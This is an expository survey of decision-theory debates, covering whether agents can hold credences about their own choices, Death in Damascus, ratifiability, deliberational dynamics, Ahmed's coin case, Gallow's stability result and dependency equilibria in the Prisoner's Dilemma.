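Some philosophers think you cannot assign probabilities to your own choice while making it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to suppose that people have subjective probabilities for things they can do or not do as they please. Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguished a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among several options is never certain that she will, or won't, take a particular one.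 The strong thesis is that she has no credence about which she will take. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi defends the strong thesis and a slightly corrected version of the weak one.

The strong thesis covers only the choice the agent is making now. Levi lets her predict other people's choices and her own future ones, as long as their probability doesn't depend on what she is now deciding. But many game theorists assume credences the thesis forbids. Aumann's common prior, for example, gives a probability to every combination of the players' acts, which implies a probability for each player's own acts. Rabinowicz thinks game theory can mostly do without such credences if each player believes the others are rational but has no view about herself. He admits he doesn't know how to do without the common prior.

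### Betting on your own order

When a bet measures a credence, only the ratio of price to prize should matter, at least for small sums. If someone would pay at most $90 for a bet that returns $200 if it rains, her credence in rain is 45%.

Suppose a diner is choosing between white wine, which is worth $10 to her, and red, which is worth $6. Before she orders, someone offers her a bet that she will order red. The prices and prizes below come from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument.

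| Price of the bet | Prize if she orders red | Red, with the bet | White, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 10 |
| $4 | $6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 10 |

The price is two thirds of the prize in both bets, but she should take the larger one and order red, and refuse the smaller one and order white. If the bets had been on rain, she would have accepted both or neither. Here her response depends on how much she can gain, so no ratio of price to prize measures how likely she thinks she is to order red.

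Levi considers a diner who prefers white wine to red, and asks what she would pay for a bet that returns $15 if she orders white. She can make sure that she wins, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $15. If we measure her credence by what she would pay, she is certain that she will order white. Levi also holds that an act she is certain not to perform is not an option for her, so red is not an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, leaving nothing for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has credences about what she will order while she is deciding.

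Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will change lanes, she should not accelerate. Similarly, a diner who has any doubt that she will order white should not pay $15 for a bet that can at best return her money. Levi answers that if the bet and the order are both under the diner's control, she has no room for this doubt, and that if the order is not under her control, she isn't deliberating about it.

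Levi seems to have the stronger argument here, and Rabinowicz concedes that bets can't measure your credences about a choice you are still making, because offering the bet changes how likely you are to choose the act. But he sees this as a flaw in the measuring method. Credence is the strength of a belief, and betting is only one sign of it. Aumann and Dreze treated bets on an opponent's choice the same way. They looked for another way to measure the player's credences rather than denying that she had any.

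Rabinowicz suggests another measure for this case too. Suppose the diner can commit to a bet on red with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. The commitment then gives her no reason to favor either wine. Let the prize be $10 and her credence that she will order red be 30%. At a price of $4, buying is worth −$1 to her and selling is worth $1. If she judges the commitment by the worse of the two, she will accept only a price of $3, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would hardly ever work in practice, since the slightest hint about which side she will be on gives her a reason to favor one wine again.

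None of this will persuade someone who thinks a credence is just a disposition to choose among gambles, as the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that Ramsey's method infers credences from choices. A bet on whether an agent will accept a gamble just adds a reward for accepting it, so her response to the bet shows what she prefers rather than what she expects. So the betting argument succeeds on Ramsey's definition of credence. Levi likewise says his version assumes that credences and betting rates coincide.

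### Are such credences idle?

Spohn also argued, more simply, that credences about an agent's own acts play no role in her decision, because she chooses the act she likes most however probable it is, and that we therefore have no reason to attribute such credences to her. Even James Joyce, who accepts these credences, agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. The probability of the act appears in neither the causal nor the evidential formula, except as a divisor when one defines a conditional credence as a ratio.

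Rabinowicz replies that an idle credence does no harm, so an agent has no reason to lose it. A diner who knows that she orders white wine nine times out of ten does not forget this when the waiter arrives. This knowledge may even help her, because she needn't spend long thinking about an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to take. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* adds the case of Bob, who enjoys defying predictions about himself. If he expects to do something, that can be a good reason for him not to do it.

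Cases with predictors provide a stronger reply than any of these. If player 2 is 70% confident that he will show heads, he is 66% confident that his opponent will, so heads is worth −0.32 to him and tails 0.32. If he is only 30% confident that he will show heads, heads is worth 0.32 and tails −0.32. His credence about his own act is not a term in the causal formula, but it fixes his credence about his opponent's act, and so determines which of his own acts has the higher value. Spohn and Levi would say that he should then have no credence about his opponent's act either. That is consistent, but he needs that credence, so they can no longer defend their thesis by saying that he loses nothing useful.

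In Newcomb's problem, Levi takes the predictor's accuracy to mean that nearly everyone it expects to take one box does so. To calculate evidential expected utility, the agent needs the reverse probability, that the predictor expected her to take one box given that she takes one. She can't derive this without a credence about the prediction, and that would give her a credence about her own choice. Levi holds that she can't have such a credence while deliberating, so he concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

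This argument depends on how one states the being's accuracy. If it is right about 99% of people who take one box and 99% of people who take both, the agent already has the probabilities that the evidential formula requires. They are usable as long as a conditional credence can exist without a credence in its condition, which Ramsey, Levi and Rabinowicz all allow. But she has to be careful about what else she accepts. Suppose she also thinks that each of the being's two predictions comes true 99% of the time. Let a be her credence that she will take one box and m her credence that the being predicted it. Then

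m = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a)

a = 0.99m + 0.01(1 − m)

The only solution is a = m = 1/2. Two innocuous-looking facts about the being's record therefore determine her exact credence about a choice she has not yet made.

### Looking through the question

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis and argues that credences about one's options have many possible uses. If the thesis were true, gaps in people's credences would appear every time they deliberated rationally, which would threaten standard principles of probability and decision theory. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis and quote several of his objections:

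- A man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry.
- Someone studies detailed evidence about an unnamed person's decision and forms credences about it. He then learns that he is that person, and his credences have to vanish.
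- Onlookers may assign probabilities to what an agent will do, but the agent may not, even though she typically has better evidence than they do.
- Her credences disappear when she starts to deliberate and return when she finishes, although Bayesians hold that credences should change only in response to evidence.

Liu and Price reply that gaps like these are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, then found new evidence at lunch. While she thinks it over, the 75% is out of date and she has no new figure yet. Her credence that the butler will strike again is suspended too. Any thinker who takes time to update will have such gaps, and deliberating is a way of updating your view of what you will do.

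Liu and Price also argue that deliberation creates a gap for a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my mind. My present beliefs are *transparent* to me in the sense that I answer a question about them by answering a question about the world. Moran says that, similarly, I normally answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what would be best to do, not by studying my past behavior. Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest whose landlady asks at breakfast whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. If he is still making up his mind, he can answer her second question only by answering the first.

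Their modest version of the thesis excludes credences that an agent bases on evidence about herself while she deliberates, but not those she reaches by deliberating, even tentatively. They concede that the thesis fails if "credence" includes a record of what she expected earlier, or if "agent" includes a phone in her pocket that predicts her choices. They therefore regard much of the dispute, including Joyce's disagreement with Levi, as terminological.

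Moran's point is convincing about toast, but less so about predictors. Player 2 can't work out which face his opponent's coin shows just by deciding what would be best, because the question isn't about what he should do. If he knows that he usually shows heads and that his opponent has studied his record, he has good evidence about her coin, and it is hard to see why he should ignore it. He is also worse off than Miss Marple, whose gap closes in time for her to decide whether to call the police. His may close only once he has made the decision he needed the credence for.

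### When success is up to you

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova objects that Hájek attacks weak versions of the thesis and misses the most plausible one. She thinks wine and dinner orders are the wrong examples, because the difficulty arises when we decide to do something hard. In a case she takes from Berislav Marušić, she is considering training for a marathon and has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will succeed would go against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

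Vavova compares this with a marathon that allots places by lottery, where the runner has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but the runner can decide to keep training and can't decide to win the lottery. If she treats her 30% record like the lottery odds, she treats something that is up to her as if it were not, and may bring about her own failure. She can still use the record in deciding how to train, just as a smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can arrange support first. On Vavova's view, then, people who are deliberating still have credences about what they will do, but those credences bear on their thinking differently.

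This is a different thesis from the claim that the credences vanish, and a more believable one. But keeping up months of training depends mostly on future choices, which Levi already allows an agent to predict. Suppose also that a sponsor paid her entry fee last week if and only if he expected her to finish the training. She still controls whether she trains but not whether he paid, and her record is evidence about the payment for her just as it would be for the bookmaker.

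### What representation theorems leave out

The dispute also affects how much we can learn about an agent's credences from a theorem like Savage's. Savage's theorem assigns credences only to states and sets of states, which are the columns of a decision table. "I take one box" is a row of the Newcomb table and isn't equivalent to any set of columns, so the theorem assigns it no credence. It also assigns none to "I get $1,000,000", which is a single cell. Some supporters of the thesis count this as an advantage of Savage's approach.

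Most theorems that let states depend on acts don't fill these gaps, because they still describe an act as a function from states to outcomes. At least one state must be compatible both with taking one box and with not taking it, because otherwise the agent could never compare the outcomes of two acts in the same state. But if there is such a state, no set of states is equivalent to taking one box.

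If the thesis is false, these theorems leave out credences that people have. They can't show on their own that all of a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, or that her preferences among acts determine all her credences. If the thesis is true, a theorem that lets states depend on acts may assign too many credences. When a state's probability varies with the act, an unconditional credence for the state and the conditional credences together imply a credence for the act, as they did for player 2.

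Jeffrey's theorem covers every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts, and Levi rejects Jeffrey's theory for that reason. Someone who accepts the theory gets a less definite result, because the same preferences can fit two sets of credences that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

The thesis matters in practice for an agent whom others predict. If it is true, she has no credences about some of the states that determine her outcome. A causal reasoner can do without them in Newcomb's problem, where one act is better in every state, but not in matching pennies. If the thesis is false, she has these credences, but they change as she deliberates, and the act that the causal formula recommends may change with them.

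## What should you do when each option looks worse once you lean towards it?

In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned this story into a decision problem, which Armendt discusses at length in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). Death keeps an appointment book, filled in weeks ahead from reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in tomorrow. He knows all this and must choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo.

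Suppose survival is worth 10 to him and death 0, and that the book is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses. Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo, assuming, against Levi and Spohn, that he can have one while he is still deciding. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.1 + 0.8p, just as it was for player 2 and his opponent's coin in matching pennies, and the causal expected utilities are

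Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p

Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

If he is sure he will stay, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 1, so he should go. If he is sure he will go, the values are reversed and he should stay. They are equal only when p, his probability of going, is 1/2, and both cities are then worth 5. If the journey reduces Aleppo's value by 1, Aleppo is worth 8 − 8p, and the values are equal at p = 7/16, where both are 4.5.

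An evidential reasoner doesn't have this problem, because he has a 10% chance of surviving in whichever city he picks. Both cities are therefore worth 1, and he stays if the journey costs anything. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) claim that a third theory, functional decision theory, handles the case better than either formula.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, proposed that an agent should judge an act by the beliefs she expects to have once she has decided on it. The test has three steps:

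1. Suppose that she has finally decided on act A.
2. Work out what credences she would then have about the states.
3. Holding those credences fixed, compare A with each alternative.

An option is *ratifiable* if, once you have decided on it, no alternative has higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who has decided to take one box expects $990,000 from doing so and $991,000 from taking both. Jeffrey hoped that requiring ratifiability would lead evidential reasoners to the causal answer in such cases.

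In Death in Damascus, both cities fail the test. A man who has decided on Aleppo values it at 1 and Damascus at 9, and the reverse holds if he has decided on Damascus. Harper pointed out in 1986 that an even mixture of the two passes, as long as Death can't foresee its outcome. But the man may have no way to randomise. In Paul Weirich's version, Death would know if he randomised and would find him wherever he was. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding an option that it didn't contain.

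### Deliberation as a process

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled what happens when the man keeps thinking. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, sets out the process as a loop:

1. Calculate the expected utility of each act from current credences.
2. Raise the credence that one will do the act that now looks best.
3. Update one's credences about the states to match.
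4. Repeat until nothing changes.

How far the credence moves in each round depends on the agent. Suppose the man starts out 20% confident that he will go to Aleppo. In each round, he subtracts the value of Damascus from the value of Aleppo and adds a tenth of the difference to this credence, so the credence falls if Damascus looks better.

| Round | Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
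|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 7.40 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 3.56 | 6.44 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 5.86 | 4.14 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 4.48 | 5.52 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 5.31 | 4.69 |

He changes his mind every time, but by less and less, and his credence approaches 50%. If he adjusted by an eighth of the difference instead, he would swing between 20% and 80% forever. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always converges in this problem, and that adjustment in rounds also converges if the agent's reactions shrink enough over time.

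In Newcomb's problem, the same process makes the agent nearly certain that they will take both boxes, because growing more confident of this never makes taking only one box look better. In Death in Damascus, it leads to a tie at p = 1/2, where the man has no reason to change his beliefs but also no reason to prefer one city to the other.

### Should Mary shoot?

Andy Egan's 2007 case is a good test of what an agent may do in this position. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She has trained well, and she doubts she will shoot. But she knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and a shaky hand, so most people who shoot miss.

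Suppose she is 70% confident that a shot would hit if she turns out to be someone who refrains, and 20% confident if she turns out to be someone who shoots. If s is her credence that she will shoot, her credence that a shot would hit is 0.7 − 0.5s, and shooting is worth 4 − 10s. At s = 0.1, shooting is worth 3, so the causal formula favors it, but once she is sure that she will shoot (s = 1), its value falls to −6.

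Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Mary to shoot, because she would be choosing an act she confidently expects to turn out worse. He concludes that causal decision theory is wrong. Armendt replies that Egan has combined an old recommendation with new beliefs. Shooting was the better act given what Mary believed at the start. Once she expects to miss, the same formula favors refraining. If she then settles on refraining, she has reason to think she lacks the lesion, which makes shooting worth 4 again. Egan's intuition rests on only the first of these changes in her beliefs, and he gives no reason for stopping there.

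This answers the charge that, under the theory, Mary should do what she expects to go badly. But it doesn't settle what she should do, and defenders of the causal theory disagree about that.

Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at the equilibrium, so Mary's credence that she will shoot should be 40%, the point at which both acts are worth 0. He also treats acting from that state of belief as a mixed act with a 40% chance of shooting. James Joyce reaches the same point by arguing that deliberation produces free information about whether she has the lesion, and that a rational agent uses all the free information she can get before deciding. Once she has used it all, the acts are tied and she may pick either.

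Armendt does not require deliberation to reach an equilibrium. In his view, Mary should do whatever has the highest causal expected utility when she stops deliberating, whether she stops because she has reached a tie, is tired or has run out of time. He points out that finding the equilibrium can be hard when a problem has many options and awkward numbers. In practice, he thinks, someone who recognises this kind of problem can skip the calculation and "just pick", and he believes that Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this advice. Joyce would also agree that it can be rational to stop early when further thought would take too much time or effort.

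In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow describes a case that shows what can go wrong if an agent may stop deliberating at any point. An agent chooses between three doors, and a perfect predictor has foreseen her choice. Door P pays $100. Door X costs her $100. Door Q pays $101 if the predictor expected her to choose X, and otherwise nothing. If she is 99.5% confident that she will choose X, then Q's expected payoff is about $100.50, which is more than P's. If she acts on that belief, she takes Q and gets nothing. If she thinks for longer, she notices that she is no longer going to choose X, and she ends up at P, the only equilibrium. Armendt can reply that her initial belief was strange for a rational person to hold, but this reply is close to Joyce's view, because it faults the belief for not surviving deliberation.

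All three philosophers permit Mary to shoot in some circumstances, so they need to explain why shooting seems wrong to so many people. Solomon suggests that the intuition comes from risk aversion, and tests this on another of Egan's cases. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He assigns a utility of 100 to living in a world without psychopaths and −1,000 to dying, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If he starts out 95% sure that he isn't one, pressing has an expected utility of 45.

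Solomon recalculates this with a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak devised for risk-averse agents. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. If Paul weights improvements by the square of their probability, pressing is worth

−1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25

and he should leave the button alone. Even without risk aversion, deliberation takes Paul to an equilibrium at which he is only about 5% confident that he will press it. This makes the causal theory look less reckless than Egan suggested. It can't help with Death in Damascus, where both cities carry the same risk.

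### Paying for a coin

In 2014 Arif Ahmed added an option to the story. For a small fee, the man can let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict how it will land. If the fee is 1, the coin is worth 5 − 1 = 4 wherever Death is waiting. The values of the two cities, 9 − 8p and 1 + 8p, always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. A causal reasoner therefore never pays for the coin, however small the fee. Yet only 10% of the people who choose without the coin survive, so their average payoff is 1, while those who use it average 4. An evidential reasoner would therefore pay up to 4 for the coin.

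In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can explain why she got less money by saying that the one-boxers had a million dollars waiting for them and she did not. That excuse isn't available here, because Death was also waiting in one of the two cities for the people who tossed the coin.

Solomon thinks the man should be indifferent even to a free coin. Death is already in one city or the other, so if the man goes to Aleppo, his objective chance of dying is either 0 or 1. Tossing the coin replaces this with a chance of one half, which is as likely to make things worse as better. But 0 and 1 are equally likely only while the man is undecided. If he has chosen Aleppo, he should be 90% confident that his chance of dying there is 1.

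Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more thorough reply in *Dicing with death* (2017). A causal reasoner's deliberation ends in indecision between the two cities, so something else, such as a whim, must move him. From his point of view, this works just like a chance device. Ahmed's objection depends on Death foreseeing the whim but not the coin, and Schwarz also considers the alternatives to this assumption. The table gives the average payoffs if Death is right 90% of the time about anything he can foresee, and if the causal reasoner always leaves the choice to his whim.

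| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the whim nor the coin | 5 | 4 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 1 |
| Only the whim | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The causal reasoner does better in two of the four cases, because he gets for free what the evidential reasoner has to pay for or can't get at all. He does worse only in the case Ahmed described.

Schwarz doubts that the causal theory recommends indecision even there. If Death can foresee the whim, staying undecided is worth only 1, but each city looks worth 5 to an undecided man, so indecision is unstable. Choosing a city is also unstable, because the other city looks better once he leans towards one. So is tossing the coin, because a man who is sure that he will toss it values the toss at 4 and going straight to Aleppo at 5. He therefore has no equilibrium, whether he decides or stays undecided.

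This contradicts Skyrms's model, in which an equilibrium always exists. Skyrms assumed that being undecided between two acts is worth the weighted average of their values. Schwarz denies in *Decision problems without equilibria* that this holds when someone can foresee or punish indecision. In a comment on the post, Gallow objects that if indecision were a further option, the theory would both require it and forbid it. Schwarz answers that indecision is a state in which deliberation may end, rather than an option, and that any special drawbacks it has should count against it.

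If there is no equilibrium, one can say that every act is irrational, that decision theory gives no answer, or that it is indeterminate which acts are permissible. One can also add a backup rule. In the 2017 post, Schwarz observes that if we rank each unstable state by its value on the supposition that the man ends up in it, deciding to toss the coin comes out best. This is the answer Ahmed wanted, but the ranking uses something very close to the evidential formula.

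A backup rule may also be tempting when an equilibrium exists. In another of Schwarz's cases, the god Dionysos has probably predicted which of three cities a traveller will visit, and his plans depend on his prediction:

| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

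Only Homs is ratifiable, because if Dionysos expected the traveller to go there, going there loses 20 and going elsewhere loses 25. But travellers who choose Homs usually lose 20, while those who choose either of the other cities usually lose 1. Schwarz can see how to defend Homs the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by arguing that the traveller can't change what Dionysos has already arranged. He isn't sure he believes this argument.

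### A safe option

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells raised a similar objection in 2019 without a coin. An envelope holds $40, and two boxes, A and B, hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor filled the boxes. If he expected the agent to take one box, he put the whole $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Since the boxes always hold $100 in total, taking one of them always has a causal expected utility of at least 50 (counting utility in dollars). A causal reasoner therefore never takes the envelope, even though most people who take a box leave with nothing.

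Joyce considers this equivalent to Ahmed's case, but Solomon argues that it isn't, because the envelope, unlike the coin, is risk-free. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 25% confident for each box. Under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, each box is worth 31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope. A causal reasoner can therefore avoid the embarrassing result by being risk-averse, or say that preferring the envelope is another case of irrational caution.

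A sequel by Spencer is harder for a risk-neutral causal reasoner to answer. Before she sees the envelope and the boxes, she can take $35 and leave. She foresees that if she goes on, she will take a box, which will bring her $7.50 on average if the predictor is right 90% of the time and divides his mistakes evenly. So she takes the $35, although going on would have let her choose a guaranteed $40.

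### Does wanting the coin break the independence axiom?

Ahmed's preference for the coin seems to conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, under which mixing the same third lottery into two others should not change how those two compare. If the man is indifferent between the two cities, leaving the fee aside, then half Aleppo and half Damascus should be exactly as good as half Damascus and half Damascus, which is simply Damascus. A fair coin between the cities should therefore be no better than either city, and so not worth paying for.

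But the axiom applies to lotteries over outcomes, and "go to Aleppo" is not an outcome. For an evidential reasoner, choosing Aleppo is a lottery with a 10% chance of survival, and so is choosing Damascus. An even mixture of those two lotteries also has a 10% chance of survival. Tossing the coin gives the man a 50% chance, because Death can foresee his choice but not the toss. The toss is therefore a third lottery, not a mixture of the other two, and preferring a 50% chance of survival to a 10% chance breaks no axiom.

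A causal reasoner describes the same options differently, because he applies one credence about where Death is to all three acts. For him, a free coin is an even mixture of the two cities, and its value is the average of 9 − 8p and 1 + 8p, which is 5 for every p. He would break the axiom by preferring the coin to both cities. The axiom doesn't settle which reasoner is right, because it applies only once the odds for each act are fixed, and the two reasoners disagree about those odds.

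In Savage's framework, the preference does violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose heads sends the man to Damascus and tails sends him to Aleppo. If the coin lands tails, tossing it has the same result as choosing Aleppo, wherever Death is, so the principle lets him ignore tails when he compares the two. If it lands heads, tossing it has the same result as choosing Damascus, which he considers equally good as Aleppo. So he should consider tossing the coin and choosing Aleppo equally good. The argument works only if Death's location has the same probability whichever act the man chooses, which is the assumption of act-state independence again.

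### The price of stable advice

Many philosophers dislike a theory whose advice changes as the agent makes up her mind. Gallow compares the causal theory's advice to a permission that is withdrawn as soon as anyone uses it. If Mary breaks her tie by picking "shoot", she learns that she is going to shoot, and shooting is no longer the better act. Armendt and Joyce accept that she will have grounds for regret. Others have looked for a *stable* theory, which Gallow defines as one that ranks an agent's options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, and so ignores her credences about what she will do. The evidential theory is stable in this sense.

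Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal version of the sure-thing principle. According to this version, if E is causally independent of the agent's choice, and two acts are equally rational supposing that E is false, then they should be ranked as they would be supposing that E is true. Two games, with numbers added for illustration, show why. In each, an agent chooses between box A and box B.

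In the first game, there is a 20% chance, whatever she chooses, that someone has put $1 in A and nothing in B. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has put $1 in the box she will not choose. If the predictor placed the money, the boxes are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. If he didn't, A is better. By the sure-thing principle, A is therefore better overall.

In the second game, the predictor puts $1 in the box she will not choose, but if she is someone who will choose A, there is a 40% chance that both boxes hold 50 cents instead. Her choice doesn't cause this. When both boxes hold 50 cents, they are equally good, so by the principle she can ignore that possibility. The remaining possibilities are symmetrical, so the boxes are equally good overall.

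The expected contents of the boxes are the same in both games:

| | If she chooses A | If she chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected contents of A | $0.20 | $1 |
| Expected contents of B | $0.80 | $0 |

Gallow assumes that, for a risk-neutral agent, a stable theory should treat a known amount and an expected amount of the same size alike. The theory must then rank the boxes the same way in both games. But the principle requires it to rank A higher in the first game and to rank the boxes equally in the second, which is a contradiction.

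The causal theory avoids the result because its ranking also depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose A. The evidential theory violates the principle in the second game. It values A at $0.20 and the alternative at nothing, only because choosing A is evidence that both boxes hold 50 cents. An evidential reasoner will not mind this, since she never accepted that she should ignore such evidence. The result is more troubling for people who want to keep the causal approach and remove only its instability. They could drop the requirement that a theory rank every pair of options, or the assumption about risk, but Gallow considers the assumptions mild and thinks these people should give up the principle instead.

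### When an evidential reasoner deliberates

The evidential theory's recommendation can also change during deliberation, if deliberating changes the evidence an agent's act gives her about the world. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a predictor can anticipate an agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows these fully, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Simon Huttegger turned this into a process in which, as she deliberates, she becomes more likely to do the act with the higher evidential value, and the probabilities of a state given each of her acts move towards each other until they are equal.

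In Newcomb's problem, this kind of deliberation always leads to taking both boxes. Taking one box has the higher evidential value only if the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given two by more than 0.1 percentage points. That gap shrinks to zero as the agent deliberates, so taking both boxes eventually becomes better and stays better.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) shows that the process works differently in the version of Death in Damascus where the journey lowers the agent's utility by 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays in Damascus, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she goes there. Staying has an expected utility of 10x and going has 9 − 10y, so she should go if x + y is less than 0.9 and stay if it is more. If x and y approach each other at the same speed, their sum stays constant, so her starting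 probabilities determine where she ends up.

Suppose Death is right about 90% of the people in each city. Then x + y = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and she stays. If he is right about only 75% of those who go to Aleppo, the sum is 0.85, and she goes. She ends up with the causal theory's credence of 7/16 in going (or its equivalent when Death's accuracy differs between the cities) only if she starts with it and the sum is exactly 0.9. Other speeds could take her to it, but Khan finds that they would have to be exactly right, which makes the agreement with the causal theory look forced.

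Khan assumes the agent's self-knowledge can remove all the evidence her act provides. Huttegger allows that it may not, for example if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. Death, who wrote his appointment book weeks before she began to deliberate, may well be such a predictor.

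## Does it help to treat a choice as evidence, or to choose a policy?

The man in Damascus keeps changing his mind because he holds Death's location fixed while he compares the two cities, even though his credence about that location depends on where he expects to go. Several theories build this dependence into the comparison. The evidential formula does so by giving each act its own probabilities for the states.

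### A partner who tends to choose as you do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more in both columns, so a causal reasoner defects. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will match her choice with probability r, whichever choice she makes. Her evidential expected utilities are

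cooperate: 3 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r

defect: 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating has the higher expected utility when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If r is 80%, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates r for players who have never met by treating a player's own choice as evidence about others in the same population. Suppose she considers every possible fraction of cooperators equally likely and regards herself as typical. Her own cooperation then counts as a first observation and raises her credence that the next person will cooperate from 1/2 to 2/3, while defecting lowers it to 1/3. So r is 2/3, and with these payoffs she should still defect, since defecting is worth 2.33 and cooperating 2. If she has already watched other people play, her own choice gives her even less evidence about the next person.

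When cooperation is worth more, a player can have reason to cooperate even if her choice is only weak evidence of what the other player will do. In Neal's version, each player can give the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for herself. The evidential formula then favors giving unless she already knows as much about how people choose as she would from watching about 1,000 people, half of whom cooperated.

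Neal thinks that both players should defect anyway. If people from one population meet at random, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners, so the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. They therefore can't point out that they are richer, as one-boxers in Newcomb's problem can. Cooperators can end up richer only if people belong to groups with different habits and meet partners from their own group, and even then nobody can change her group by cooperating.

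Neal also describes a voter who supports the liberal candidate in a large election. She is conscientious, and most conscientious people support the conservative. She treats her decision as evidence of whether other conscientious people will vote, but not of what anyone else will do. By the evidential formula, this counts against voting, because her vote would be evidence of a high turnout among her opponents. That seems a bizarre reason to stay at home. An evidential reasoner can reply that if she has already noticed how inclined she is to vote, she will learn little more about the others by voting.

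### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn applied the evidential comparison to both players at once. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, wanted to show that cooperation can be rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once. Let p(a, b) be the probability that Ann does a while Bob does b, and let u be Ann's utility. The distribution p is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every act a that Ann might do and every alternative a′,

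Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

where the sums run over Bob's acts b, and if the same holds for Bob. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, Ann keeps the probabilities p(b | a) on both sides, so she asks how a′ would do against the Bob she expects when she is about to do a. Spohn lets her expectations of Bob change with her act. The mediator's scheme in the game of chicken is therefore a correlated equilibrium but not a dependency equilibrium, because the evidential formula favors driving on.

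If Ann never does a′, then p(b | a′) has no value. Spohn therefore treats p as the limit of distributions that give every combination of acts some probability. For mutual cooperation in the game above, let both players defect with a small probability ε, let each of the two mismatched outcomes have probability ε², and let both players cooperate the rest of the time. As ε shrinks towards zero, three things happen:

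- The probability that both cooperate approaches 1.
- The probability that Bob cooperates, given that Ann does, approaches 1.
- The probability that Bob defects, given that Ann does, is 1/(1 + ε), which also approaches 1.

In the limit, cooperating is worth 3 to Ann and defecting is worth 1. The same is true for Bob, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

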